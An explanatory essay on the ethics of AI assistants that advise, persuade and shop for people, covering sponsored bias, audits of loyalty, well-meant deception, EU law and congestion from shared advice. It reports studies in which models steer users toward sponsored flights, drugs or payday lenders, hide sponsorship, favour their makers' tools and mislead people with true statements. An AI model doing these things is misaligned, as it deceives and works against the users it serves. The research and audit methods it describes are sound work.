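Wu and colleagues studied simulated requests, not live booking sites, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones in their tests. Newer models do not necessarily treat customers better. In the study, larger or later models did so in the Claude and Gemini families, and slightly in the GPT family, but they treated customers worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

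*Just Ask for a Table* added ten models that are free to download, some released as recently as April 2026. The models recommended the sponsored flight between 17% and 81% of the time, and all ten did so more often for customers who seemed well off. They also promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials. The researchers counted any answer that contained phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against such a loan would also count. They checked 30 answers and concluded that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but a sample that small can't rule out an error several times larger.

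*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested 12 models on 33 cases written by doctors. Placing a clearly labelled advertisement before the case raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The study did not tell the models to favour anyone, and the advertisement only described the product, so the models could not have been obeying a sponsor's instruction.

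*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026) reports that the effect of advertisements on the models' drug recommendations varied greatly between companies. It exceeded 20 points for the three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. The advertisements shifted choices between acceptable drugs and did not lead the models to recommend unsuitable ones, which makes the influence less dangerous but harder to detect. Only 29.9% of answers mentioned the advertisement.

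Results for later OpenAI models are mixed. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a shopper on a simulated site that placed sponsored products near the top of the search results. The rate at which the model bought the best product fell from 100% to 63.3%. By contrast, a mild instruction to favour the sponsor had no effect on GPT-6 Sol in Li's simulation.

A model's own maker can also benefit from its advice. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* found that AI coding agents usually choose their maker's tools when they build software that needs a language model. OpenAI's Codex did so nearly every time, and Anthropic's Claude did so more than 80% of the time. When the researchers told the agents that the rival's product was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not. Greater familiarity with their makers' tools may explain the agents' choices. Still, Claude's good results with outside sponsors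 don't show that it would put users first when Anthropic's own sales are at stake.

### When the customer's software does the shopping

In these shopping and coding tests, a software agent chooses on a person's behalf. A seller then has to persuade the agent, which has its own weaknesses, and the person may never see the offer.

Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five language models with human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The models looked at more products than people did and were less deterred by a low position in the list. They tended to overlook products in the middle, and position influenced their final choices mainly when they did little reasoning. A seller's exposure could therefore depend on how much reasoning the buyer has paid for.

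Promotional language can also sway AI agents. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two OpenAI models pairs of software tools to choose between. Adding praise to a tool's description made the models pick it more often, sometimes even when the tool couldn't handle the size of the task. When the two descriptions were identical, the models picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Listing the tools' specifications in separate fields helped the models choose a suitable one.

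A "Sponsored" label has more effect on agents than it had on the e-book shoppers. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents penalise products with the label and favour those the platform endorses. The penalty protects users from some bad offers, but it can make them miss the best product when that product is sponsored. Sellers also have a reason to avoid the label and seek an endorsement such as a badge. A good position can outweigh the penalty. In *CAVEAT*, moving an inferior product into a labelled sponsored place near the top raised its purchases from none in 60 trials to 48.

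The penalty also depends on whom the agent is told it works for. In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (September 2026), Wadi and Ma varied this part of the instructions. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents penalised sponsored items less when the instructions said they were working for a booking platform. The same model can therefore be more or less willing to choose sponsored items because of an instruction the user may never see.

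Pouryousef and colleagues looked for real advertisements aimed at agents in services that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol. Only 0.57% of the 101,363 open services they reached showed evidence of advertising, but they could not survey services that require a login. They also found 173 advertising networks already selling space in agents' tools or in chatbots' answers.

Where advertisements did appear, the agents learned little about them. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements were explicitly labelled as sponsored, and the destinations of about two-thirds of the links were hidden. Many services changed their advertisements when a query suggested that the user wanted to buy something, but did not change their disclosures.

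Even a perfect advertising label may never reach the user, because the service sends it to the model, and the model may leave it out of its response. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching a standard set of facts to every advertisement, including who paid for it, why the service chose it and where the link leads. The user's app could then display these facts regardless of what the model wrote. This would help users who review a purchase before it goes through, but not those who leave the whole decision to the agent.

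When an agent spends a user's money without asking, its loyalty matters more than disclosure. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that an agent instructed to favour certain sellers despite lower prices elsewhere is not working entirely for its user. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* recommends that policymakers ensure either that agents work for users or that users understand when they don't. The second option seems too weak when users don't approve each purchase.

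*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents should promote a wider range of interests rather than show "single-minded loyalty" to anyone. It describes a buyer and a seller whose agents come from the same company and negotiate a price. The company can't get the best price for both users, but it could let each agent bargain for its own user without sharing what the other is willing to pay, as two lawyers from one firm might do when separated by an information barrier.

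### What an audit of loyalty should measure

An auditor who sees an assistant recommend a sponsored flight can't tell whether the sponsorship made the difference. The assistant might have recommended it anyway. The auditor therefore has to run the same request with and without the commercial interest, and measure two things:

$$\Delta=P(\text{sponsored}\mid\text{interest})-P(\text{sponsored}\mid\text{no interest})$$

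$$L=\text{average value to the user without the interest}-\text{average value with it}$$

$\Delta$ measures how far the company's interest steers recommendations, and $L$ measures how much users lose as a result. Liu (2026) audited simulated travel agents and found a $\Delta$ of 7.7 extra recommendations per 100 sessions because of commissions.

Auditors need both numbers. In the drug study, $\Delta$ was 12.6 points, but the loss to patients may have been small because all the drugs were acceptable. Together, the other three drugs in each case still lost about a fifth of their recommendations, which matters to anyone who cares about fairness to providers. A strict fiduciary would also object to any $\Delta$ above zero, because the company's interest has affected the advice.

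Small effects take many trials to detect. With 100 trials in each condition and rates near 50%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 14 points, so a test of that size could miss an effect like Liu's. With 1,000 trials in each condition, that margin falls to about four points.

An average can also hide who is harmed. When Li's assistant asked slanted questions, the average loss was 0.055 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. All of the loss came from the 24 of 40 cases in which the sponsored product was not the best choice, and the average loss in those cases was 0.091. Auditors should report results separately for such cases and for richer and poorer users. They should also test dangerous products separately, because an assistant that recommends flights fairly may still send desperate people to payday lenders.

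The audit has to cover the whole conversation. Li imagines two people shopping for headphones who both say that comfort matters more to them than battery life. The first cares most about comfort, but the second cares most about a third feature, which the assistant never asked about. The assistant recommends the same comfortable pair to both. That pair is worth 0.80 to the first shopper but only 0.53 to the second, for whom the rival pair would have been worth 0.76. An auditor would find the two conversations identical. Li had an AI judge check 20 recommendations made after slanted questions, and it rated all of them consistent with what the shopper had said, although five left the shopper clearly worse off.

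AI judges can also disagree with one another or fail to return a verdict. *Just Ask for a Table* had three models grade the same answers about flights, and they put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. They disagreed even more about whether an answer had concealed the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues' figures on concealment came from a single AI judge, so they are less certain than they look. The replication's first attempt put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 4.7%, because the judge had used up its word limit on reasoning and returned no verdict. Auditors should publish their code and have people check a sample of the grades.

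Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, collected 18,576 human judgments on where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. They then asked eight leading models to make the same comparisons. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their choices when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions.

The human judgments also show that keeping advertisements out of the advice doesn't remove the conflict of interest. When the researchers moved only the advertisement and left the answer unchanged, people tended to dislike the most visible positions, and they preferred the advertisement nearer the end when it was labelled. An owner paid by the click has a reason to put it somewhere more visible. An audit of a service like ChatGPT should therefore record where advertisements appear as well as whether they change the answers.

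Most of these tests study a model in isolation. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel recommendations, notes that it leaves out the search that decides which hotels the model sees, and any instructions and safeguards a commercial product adds. Researchers have begun to study live services. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees real advertisements on ChatGPT's free and low-cost versions. Such studies show what users actually see, but outsiders can't switch off the sponsorship to find out what the assistant would have said without it.

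A regulator could require the owner of an AI assistant to keep a version without any commercial interest and let auditors compare how both versions answer the same requests. The auditors would have to repeat the test whenever the owner changed the model, its instructions or its sponsors. They would also have to check that the comparison version was neutral, since an owner could hide bias in the live assistant by slanting both versions.

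## Whether a good aim permits deception or emotional pressure

Even an owner with nothing to sell may find that lying works better than telling the truth. The 1999 paper that set out the eight principles describes a hypothetical bathroom scale designed to encourage healthy eating. The scale shows a teenage girl a weight below her real one to lower her risk of an eating disorder. Its maker wants to help her, and she is better off if the plan works.

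The paper still rejects the scale. People tend to trust machines, but if the girl found out her real weight elsewhere, she would stop believing the scale and might distrust persuasive technology in general.

The accuracy principle therefore has no exceptions, but the disclosure principle allows an exception for ethical goals. The maker could not show the girl a false weight, but it could perhaps build a scale that shows no number on days when her weight has gone up, without telling her why. She would probably conclude that the scale was faulty, which is also false.

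The argument from trust does not fully explain why the two principles differ. People lose trust over a lie only if they discover it, and discovering a secret method can also make them lose a lot of trust. A better reason to be strict about false facts is that people use facts for purposes the maker never thought of. The girl might give her weight to a doctor who needs it to calculate a dose of medicine. If the maker sells a million scales and one girl in a thousand does this, a thousand doctors will get the wrong weight.

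Human persuaders also mislead people for their own good. Brown (2024), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, argues that much public health advice about risk looks informative but distorts the evidence.

Definitions do not settle whether a good aim permits deception or emotional pressure. According to *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, Fogg's definition of persuasive technology rules out coercion and deception, so it would exclude the lying scale, while a later definition includes systems that work against their users' interests. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* explains that bioethicists often use "manipulation" for everything between reasoned argument and coercion. That usage puts the scale's lie in the same category as a frightening photograph on a cigarette packet, although many people would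 judge the two differently.

### Lies and guilt on the footbridge

In *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?*, Guerini, Pianesi and Stock (2014) compared people's judgments of lies and emotional pressure. They adapted the *trolley problem*, a set of cases in which someone can save many people by causing the death of one. In the bystander case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a switch would send it towards one person instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man off a bridge into its path. The catastrophe case is the same as the footbridge case, except that the trolley is carrying a virus towards a bomb, and the explosion would start an epidemic that kills half the world's population.

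In the experiment, a voice over an intercom urges a man called Alex to act. The voice belongs to either a stationmaster or an intelligent surveillance system. The researchers asked 124 psychology students in northern Italy whether it was morally acceptable for the persuader to use each message. Each student judged four messages in all three cases, all from the same persuader.

| Message in the footbridge case | Found it acceptable in this case | Found this type acceptable across all cases |
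|---|---|---|
| **Argument:** the man will die, but his body will save five people | 43% | 57% |
| **Lie:** the man's weight will trigger a device that stops the trolley, and he can't die from the fall | 40% | 55% |
| **Argument with praise:** you will also become a hero | 35% | 37% |
| **Argument with guilt:** if you don't save them, you will feel guilty for the rest of your life | 22% | 24% |

Overall, the students approved of lies about as often as honest arguments, but approved of both emotional messages significantly less often. This is surprising because the emotional messages contained the whole honest argument. Adding one sentence about guilt cut approval by 33 percentage points. Whether the persuader was a person or a machine made no significant difference.

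A second study, with 237 Americans, produced a similar ranking. Stock, Guerini and Pianesi report in *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems* that 81% agreed that persuasion by machines was, in general, morally unacceptable, but this attitude had no effect on how they judged particular messages. Participants also disagreed widely, which the averages did not show. About a third saw no moral value in persuasion by machines, 38% were neutral about it and tolerant of lies, and 29% viewed it favourably but preferred plain argument.

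Stock and colleagues suggest that people tolerate the lie because the liar takes the responsibility. Alex has not chosen to kill anyone if he believes that the man will survive. The guilt message leaves that choice with Alex and makes it more painful.

These ratings show what the participants would accept, not what is right. If 55% approval made a lie permissible, the lie would become wrong as soon as a few people changed their minds. An owner can still use the ratings to see which methods people are likely to resent. The ratings also give a reason to doubt any theory on which every lie is worse than every emotional appeal, since many people evidently disagree.

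They are a poor guide to the case of the bathroom scale, however. The participants were onlookers who knew the truth, and nobody asked them how Alex would feel when he learned it. The lie to Alex also saved other people's lives, whereas the scale deceives the girl for her own good, which also raises the problem of paternalism.

Stock and colleagues hope that persuasive systems will eventually adapt to each person's moral attitudes. This could be considerate if the systems avoided methods that the person objects to. But someone who accepts a lie told to Alex in an emergency has not agreed to let an app lie to them about their own diet.

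Their paper also describes a more ordinary dilemma. A system is meant to persuade a man to take polluting waste to a distant depot but has no convincing argument for the trip. It could lie to him about a fine or argue honestly for the second-best option, which is to label the waste and leave it at his building's collection point. Unless the waste is very dangerous, the honest option seems better, and the city can introduce a real fine if it wants people to worry about one.

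### The norms of honest discussion

The philosopher Andreas Spahn proposed judging persuasive technology as a form of communication. He drew on *discourse ethics*, a theory developed by Jürgen Habermas and others, which bases moral norms on what people must assume when they try to reach an understanding. A speaker who wants to convince someone implicitly claims to be sincere, and claims that the message is comprehensible, true and legitimate to say.

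The girl's scale fails on truth and sincerity, even if its purpose is kind. Emotional messages can pass, as when a doctor frightens a smoker with accurate figures, because the fear fits the danger. An app that presented a one-in-10,000 risk as a threat to everybody would fail on truth, and one that repeated an accurate warning forty times a day might fail on legitimacy.

The main objection to Spahn's proposal is that most persuasive technology does not take part in a discussion. A car that beeps until the driver fastens his seat belt gives him no reasons, and he cannot argue with it. Only the designer could be sincere, and the designer is not there. People in an honest discussion must also be open to changing their minds, but the designer of a persuader has usually already decided on the outcome.

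The objection is right about the beeping car, but Spahn's norms can still apply to its designer, who can tell drivers why the car beeps and let them judge whether the reason is good. The alarm would work just as well with the reason printed on the dashboard, whereas the scale would stop working if its maker printed on it that the weight was false.

The objection is weaker for chatbots because they can give reasons and respond to replies. But when an owner instructs a chatbot to defend a policy whatever the user says, the discussion is not sincere. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a chatbot that was instructed to hide its aim, so it failed the sincerity requirement even though nearly all its claims were accurate.

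### Whether persuasive systems need falsehoods

To justify a well-meant lie, a system's owner has to show that the truth would not have worked. Experiments with chatbots suggest that the truth often does work, although systems built to persuade can still make many false claims.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The models used one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying information. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, mostly with another language model. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

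Telling the models to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, the most of any strategy, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as they could. But it also made some models less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. Other changes had mixed effects:

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
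|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Having open models generate several replies and send the one rated most persuasive | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training open models on successful conversations | +0.3* | +4.9 |
| Telling a Llama model to make up information | −0.7* | −2.5 |

*Not statistically significant.

The last row matters most for the ethics of lying. Permission to invent facts did not make the model more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction only slightly changed how often the model was wrong. Across the whole study, models persuaded more people when they made more factual claims, but making more false claims gave them no further advantage. False claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds.

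The by-product can still be large. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained 22.1 factual claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages for the whole study were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Multiplying these gives the approximate number of inaccurate claims per conversation:

$$22.1\times0.297\approx 6.6,\qquad 5.6\times0.160\approx 0.9 .$$

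An owner who tuned a chatbot only for persuasion could therefore expose people to about seven times as many false claims without asking it to lie.

Later experiments found that AI could out-persuade even champion debaters in written conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, attribute this mainly to the amount of information AI can supply. When they limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than coached debaters. People could hardly tell when the information was wrong. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the other side had lied was 0.05, which is close to no relationship.

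The same researchers also tested persuasion for a good cause. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a professional fundraiser or to an AI instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Compared with people who chatted about something else, those who talked to the fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The researchers did not test a deceptive appeal, which might have raised more. The facts may not have persuaded people by reason alone, since participants also rated the AI higher on stirring their emotions and making them expect to regret not giving.

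Newer models may be able to supply a lot of information with fewer errors. The chatbot that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested in July 2026 made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 study, and 95.7% of its claims met the standard for accuracy. However, they tested only one model on one set of policies.

An owner can also insist on accuracy. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments made it much less able to mislead people but only slightly less able to correct them. Without the instruction, it raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for a theory and lowered it by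 12.9 when it argued against. With the instruction, it raised belief by 4.6 points and lowered it by 11.0.

The model kept some of that power to mislead because it could still *palter*, or mislead with true statements, by stressing suspicious facts and leaving out their context. A rule that checks the accuracy of one sentence at a time would miss this, as it would miss the scale that hides the girl's weight on certain days.

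The experiments also cast doubt on the idea that lies destroy trust. In the first, people the model had misled trusted AI more afterwards. Lies damage trust only if people detect them, and listening carefully may not be enough. In one of the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did significantly better when arguing for true claims than for false ones, but language models did not. People may find it hard to argue well for claims they know are false.

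A well-meant lie is therefore easiest to justify in an emergency such as Alex's, when there is no time to explain. That justification doesn't apply to a health app that users interact with every day, because there is plenty of time to explain.

### What the European Union prohibits

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. The main ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

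1. A company or other organisation puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
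4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission explains how it interprets the ban in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, but these guidelines are not binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* points out.

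Good intentions do not exempt a system from the ban. The guidelines describe a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and encourages dangerous amounts of exercise, although its owner wants to help them live healthily. The system is illegal if some users are likely to suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, and the owner has not taken suitable precautions. The ban can also cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, and influence that people notice but cannot resist.

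The ban's requirement of significant harm explains most of what it leaves out. The girl's scale, if it counts as AI, deceives her but would probably not harm her seriously unless the false weight led to something like a dangerous dose of medicine. The persuasive chatbot in the e-book experiment would fall outside the ban for the same reason. Because the effect on each individual must be significant, the ban might also allow a system that tricked a million people out of two euros each. Consumer law covers some of these cases, since it can treat even accurate information as misleading if the presentation distorts people's decisions.

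The European Commission says the ban allows persuasion that appeals to emotions as well as reason, provided that its aims are open, its information is accurate and people remain free to choose. Ordinary advertising is not in itself manipulative. A second ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It requires significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision.

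The law thus prevents some of the worst results of manipulation without requiring honesty. That is understandable in a ban with such heavy fines, but an owner's compliance does not prove that a well-meant deception is acceptable.

### Asking to be persuaded

Pressure can count as help when the person has consented to it. A man might ask an app to pester him every evening until he goes for a walk. Its reminders may be as tiresome as those of an app that nags people into buying something, but he chose both the aim and the method. The Commission's guidelines go further and would allow a language course to use subliminal techniques if it told its users about them and they freely agreed.

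The man's request covers only what he asked for, so it does not entitle the app to nag him about buying walking shoes or frighten him with an invented heart problem. He must also be able to change his mind, but this conflicts with his wish for the app to overrule him on evenings when he feels lazy. One compromise would let him cancel tomorrow's reminders at any time, but tonight's only if he reports that he is ill or injured.

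Consent to deception is harder to arrange, because a lie usually stops working once the person knows about it. If the girl agrees to a scale that subtracts exactly 2 kilograms, she will add them back. If she agrees to one that subtracts a random amount between 1 and 3 kilograms and it shows 50, she knows only that she weighs between 51 and 53. The reading is less precise, but nobody has deceived her, because she knows how to interpret it. She could also agree to a scale that sends her weight to her doctor without showing it to her. If either design would protect her as well as the lie, there is no need to lie to her.

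She may be too young to decide this alone, and a parent would normally have to agree as well. A parent's agreement might justify hiding the number from a small child. It is a much weaker reason to deceive a sixteen-year-old, who could understand the problem and help choose the solution.

A person who consents also gives up only their own grounds for complaint. Alex might have agreed in advance that the stationmaster could lie to him in an emergency, but the man on the footbridge had not agreed to anything.

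## Best advice for a few people or workable advice for many

An owner with no sponsor and no wish to deceive may still have to choose between helping a few users a lot and helping many users less. Suppose a health app could tell everyone with high blood pressure to give up salt and alcohol and run four times a week. Most people who followed this plan would get better, but few would follow it. A milder plan would attract many more people but help each of them less. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, point out that most algorithms choose recommendations as if people will follow them perfectly. When people follow advice only some of the time, the best plan to recommend can differ from the best plan to follow.

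### What people want an app to recommend

Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020), in *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, recruited 1,589 Americans online and showed each two screens from an imaginary app. One screen gave advice that usually works but few people follow, and the other gave advice that many people follow but works less often. The advice was about driving to catch a flight, investing for retirement, training for a 5-kilometre race or living more healthily. In the flight scenario, the more effective route looked wrong because it doubled back and covered a much longer distance.

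Some participants read that the effective advice had a 90% chance of success and that 15% of users would follow it, while the popular advice had a 15% chance of success and 90% would follow it. The others read that the effective advice had a 60% chance of success and 45% would follow it, while the popular advice had a 45% chance and 60% would follow it. All participants read that a user who followed neither had a 1% chance of success. They answered as the app's developer, as its user or as a judge of which screen was more ethical.

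Of the 817 people in the final analysis, 80.5% preferred the effective advice. The share was 74% for both running and health, 81% for investing and 90% for the flight. It hardly varied with the role people took, and the size of the gap between the two options had no detectable effect.

The researchers excluded nearly half of the people they recruited. Many had failed an attention check, and 444 had wrongly assumed that they could infer how many people would follow advice from how effective it was. Only 65.9% of those 444 preferred the effective advice. Real apps have users who would fail such a test, so the 80.5% among the remaining participants is probably too high for the general public. Adding the 444 back gives 75%.

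Dove and colleagues suggest that their participants resembled people in studies of moral dilemmas, who tend to avoid options that are worse for an individual even if they do more good overall. To check this, let $a$ be the share of users who follow the advice and $p$ its chance of success. The share of all users who succeed is

$$S=a\,p+(1-a)\times 0.01 .$$

| Advice | Works for | Followed by | Overall success |
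|---|---|---|---|
| Effective, wide gap | 90% | 15% | 14.35% |
| Popular, wide gap | 15% | 90% | 13.60% |
| Effective, narrow gap | 60% | 45% | 27.55% |
| Popular, narrow gap | 45% | 60% | 27.40% |

The totals are almost equal, and the effective advice is slightly ahead both times. People who chose it were therefore deciding who would succeed and how, without giving up overall success for the sake of a few individuals. Out of 10,000 drivers, 1,350 catch their flights with either the effective route or the popular one. But 7,650 drivers miss their flights after following the app's advice to take the popular route, compared with 150 for the effective route. An owner who cares about the people who trust the app's advice has a good reason to prefer the effective route.

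The comparison changes if falling short of the goal is still worth something. A runner who wanted to finish in 26 minutes and takes 27 is still fitter than before. If following the advice and falling short is worth a fraction $b$ of full success, the wide-gap totals become

$$0.1435+0.015\,b\quad\text{(effective)},\qquad 0.136+0.765\,b\quad\text{(popular)}.$$

The popular advice does more good when $b$ exceeds 0.01, and the same is true for the narrow gap. Participants did not learn what partial progress was worth, so the study can't show whether they were sacrificing any of it. Some participants who chose the popular advice for investing or health said it would help more people get part of the way. Nobody gave that reason in the flight scenario, where partial progress is worth nothing.

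### When one plan does more good overall

The choice is harder when the totals differ. Suppose the health app's strict plan works for 90% of those who follow it and its mild plan for 10%. Of 10,000 users, 1,500 could follow either plan, 7,500 could follow only the mild one, and 1,000 would follow neither. The table shows each group's chance of success.

| What the app recommends | The 1,500 | The 7,500 | The 1,000 | Total successes |
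|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| The strict plan to everyone | 90% | 1% | 1% | 1,435 |
| The mild plan to everyone | 10% | 10% | 1% | 910 |
| To each user, the plan they can keep to | 90% | 10% | 1% | 2,110 |

If the app has to give everyone the same advice, an owner that wants the most successes will recommend the strict plan, while one that gives priority to the worst off will recommend the mild plan. Neither plan helps the 1,000, but the mild one gives the 7,500 a one-in-ten chance of success instead of one in a hundred. It also produces 525 fewer successes in total. An owner that cares only about equal chances should recommend neither plan.

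That last result is absurd, but a milder form of the same mistake can occur in real systems. Ekstrand and Pera (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, note that users do not usually compete for good recommendations. Training a recommender to minimise differences in quality between groups can make those groups compete, sometimes leaving the majority with much worse recommendations. If a music service works badly for listeners in one region because its information about their songs is poor, the company should improve the information.

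The choice between the strict and mild plans should depend partly on why people can't keep to the strict one. If it requires free evenings and a gym membership, the people it leaves out are likely to be poorer and may well be sicker, which is a strong reason to recommend the mild plan. The case for the mild plan is much weaker for a race that people enter for fun. One participant in the study by Dove and colleagues wrote that it was "up to the individual" whether to follow investment advice, which seems fair when the individual is really able to follow it. If the mild plan worked for more than about 16% of those who kept to it, it would also produce more successes than the strict plan, and the conflict would disappear.

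The owner should not call the mild plan the best, whichever plan it recommends. It can say that a stricter plan works better for people who can manage it.

### When everyone follows the same advice

Advice about roads, jobs and school places can become worse as more people follow it, whereas one person's lower blood pressure takes nothing away from anyone else's.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied this with a game about two identical roads. If $n$ of $N$ drivers choose a road, the trip takes $20+80n/N$ minutes, so everyone needs 60 minutes when the drivers split evenly and 100 when they all choose the same road. The drivers were 50 AI agents running on one OpenAI model. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned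 that many drivers would probably switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other road and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any one agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

The warning was self-defeating because all the agents reacted to it in the same way. Groups of people who saw the same message averaged 62 minutes, probably because some tended to follow such tips and others to avoid them. Agents running on Claude and Gemini models also became more reluctant to take the recommended road, but they lost only 3 to 5 minutes as a result.

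Groups of AI agents can do better if something makes their members choose differently from one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents competed to get up to eight jobs done. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs with no number in their instructions, 5.12 when all nine agents saw the same number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The different numbers broke the tie between otherwise identical agents. They did not help groups using a model called Haiku, which made the same choice every time.

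Giving each user a loyal agent does not solve the problem either. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own. When researchers had to share a computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30%, even though they could message each other. In a simulated clinic, better instructions improved the team's results a great deal, and it ended up ahead of the single agent. So users might be able to keep their own agents if someone sets good common rules. That arrangement would give one owner less power than a single agent for everybody would.

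The same problem affects people looking for work. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with about 92,000 unemployed people in Denmark. Some saw advice on the official job site about vacancies in their field, other occupations that might suit them, or both. In regions where fewer than half of job seekers got advice, it raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% over the next year. Where more than three-quarters got it, the gain vanished because recipients were competing with one another for similar jobs. The same researchers' summary for IZA World of Labor, *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, puts the gain in the first group of regions at only "more than 5%".

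An employment service with advice like this could help half its clients, or treat them all alike and help none. A lottery would give every client an equal chance of receiving the advice. Giving priority to the worst off may work better here, because suggesting other occupations mainly helped people who had been searching in fields with poor prospects.

Better still, the service could send people to different places. In *ReCon*, Mashayekhi and Lijffijt (2023) developed a method that spreads vacancies more evenly over job seekers while still taking account of how well each job suits them. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues matched about 800,000 job seekers in France with firms to maximise total employment. The job-finding rate rose by 1%, a small gain that is still meaningful at that scale.

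### Spreading recommendations among students

In New York City, pupils applying to high school rank their choices from more than 900 programmes, and an algorithm assigns the places. The city tells applicants their chance of getting into a programme, and a "high" chance means at least 99%. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that recommending every suitable programme to every eligible pupil would make many of those "high" ratings wrong. Pupils with the fewest good schools nearby would suffer most.

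The researchers therefore worked in two steps. They used the previous year's applications to estimate how many pupils they could send to each programme before too many would be turned away, and set a limit for each. They then shared out the recommendations within those limits so as to maximise

$$\sum_i \sqrt{k_i},$$

where $k_i$ is the number that pupil $i$ receives. A first recommendation adds 1 to this sum and a second adds only 0.41, so the method gives as many pupils as possible one recommendation before it gives anyone two.

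In a trial, 16.4% of the 444 pupils who received recommendations applied to a recommended programme. In the comparison group, 10.5% applied to one the method would have recommended to them. Of the pupils who received recommendations, 5.6% got a place, compared with 3.3% of the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. No recommended programme rejected a pupil who had received the recommendation.

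Sharing work among plumbers may leave customers slightly worse off, but sharing school recommendations among pupils benefits the users themselves. A pupil can attend only one school, so a fifth recommendation helps her less than a first one helps another pupil. Distributing recommendations more fairly is therefore also likely to produce more good matches.

### Who takes the slow road

Often the options are not equally good, and somebody has to accept the worse one. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn and Jeong, 2007) describes a short, narrow bridge and a long, broad freeway. Suppose 100 people drive to work every morning. The freeway always takes 60 minutes, and the bridge takes 0.6 minutes for each driver on it. The bridge is never slower than the freeway, so an app that recommends the best route for each driver individually sends everyone over it, and they all take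 60 minutes. If the app sent half of them by the freeway, those drivers would still take 60 minutes, but the other half would take 30.

Coordination cuts total travel time from 6,000 minutes to 4,500. The ratio of the two totals is 4/3, the same as in a classic example by the economist Pigou that *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) discusses. Nobody is worse off than before, but the freeway drivers have reason to complain, because the other half of the town gets to work in half the time.

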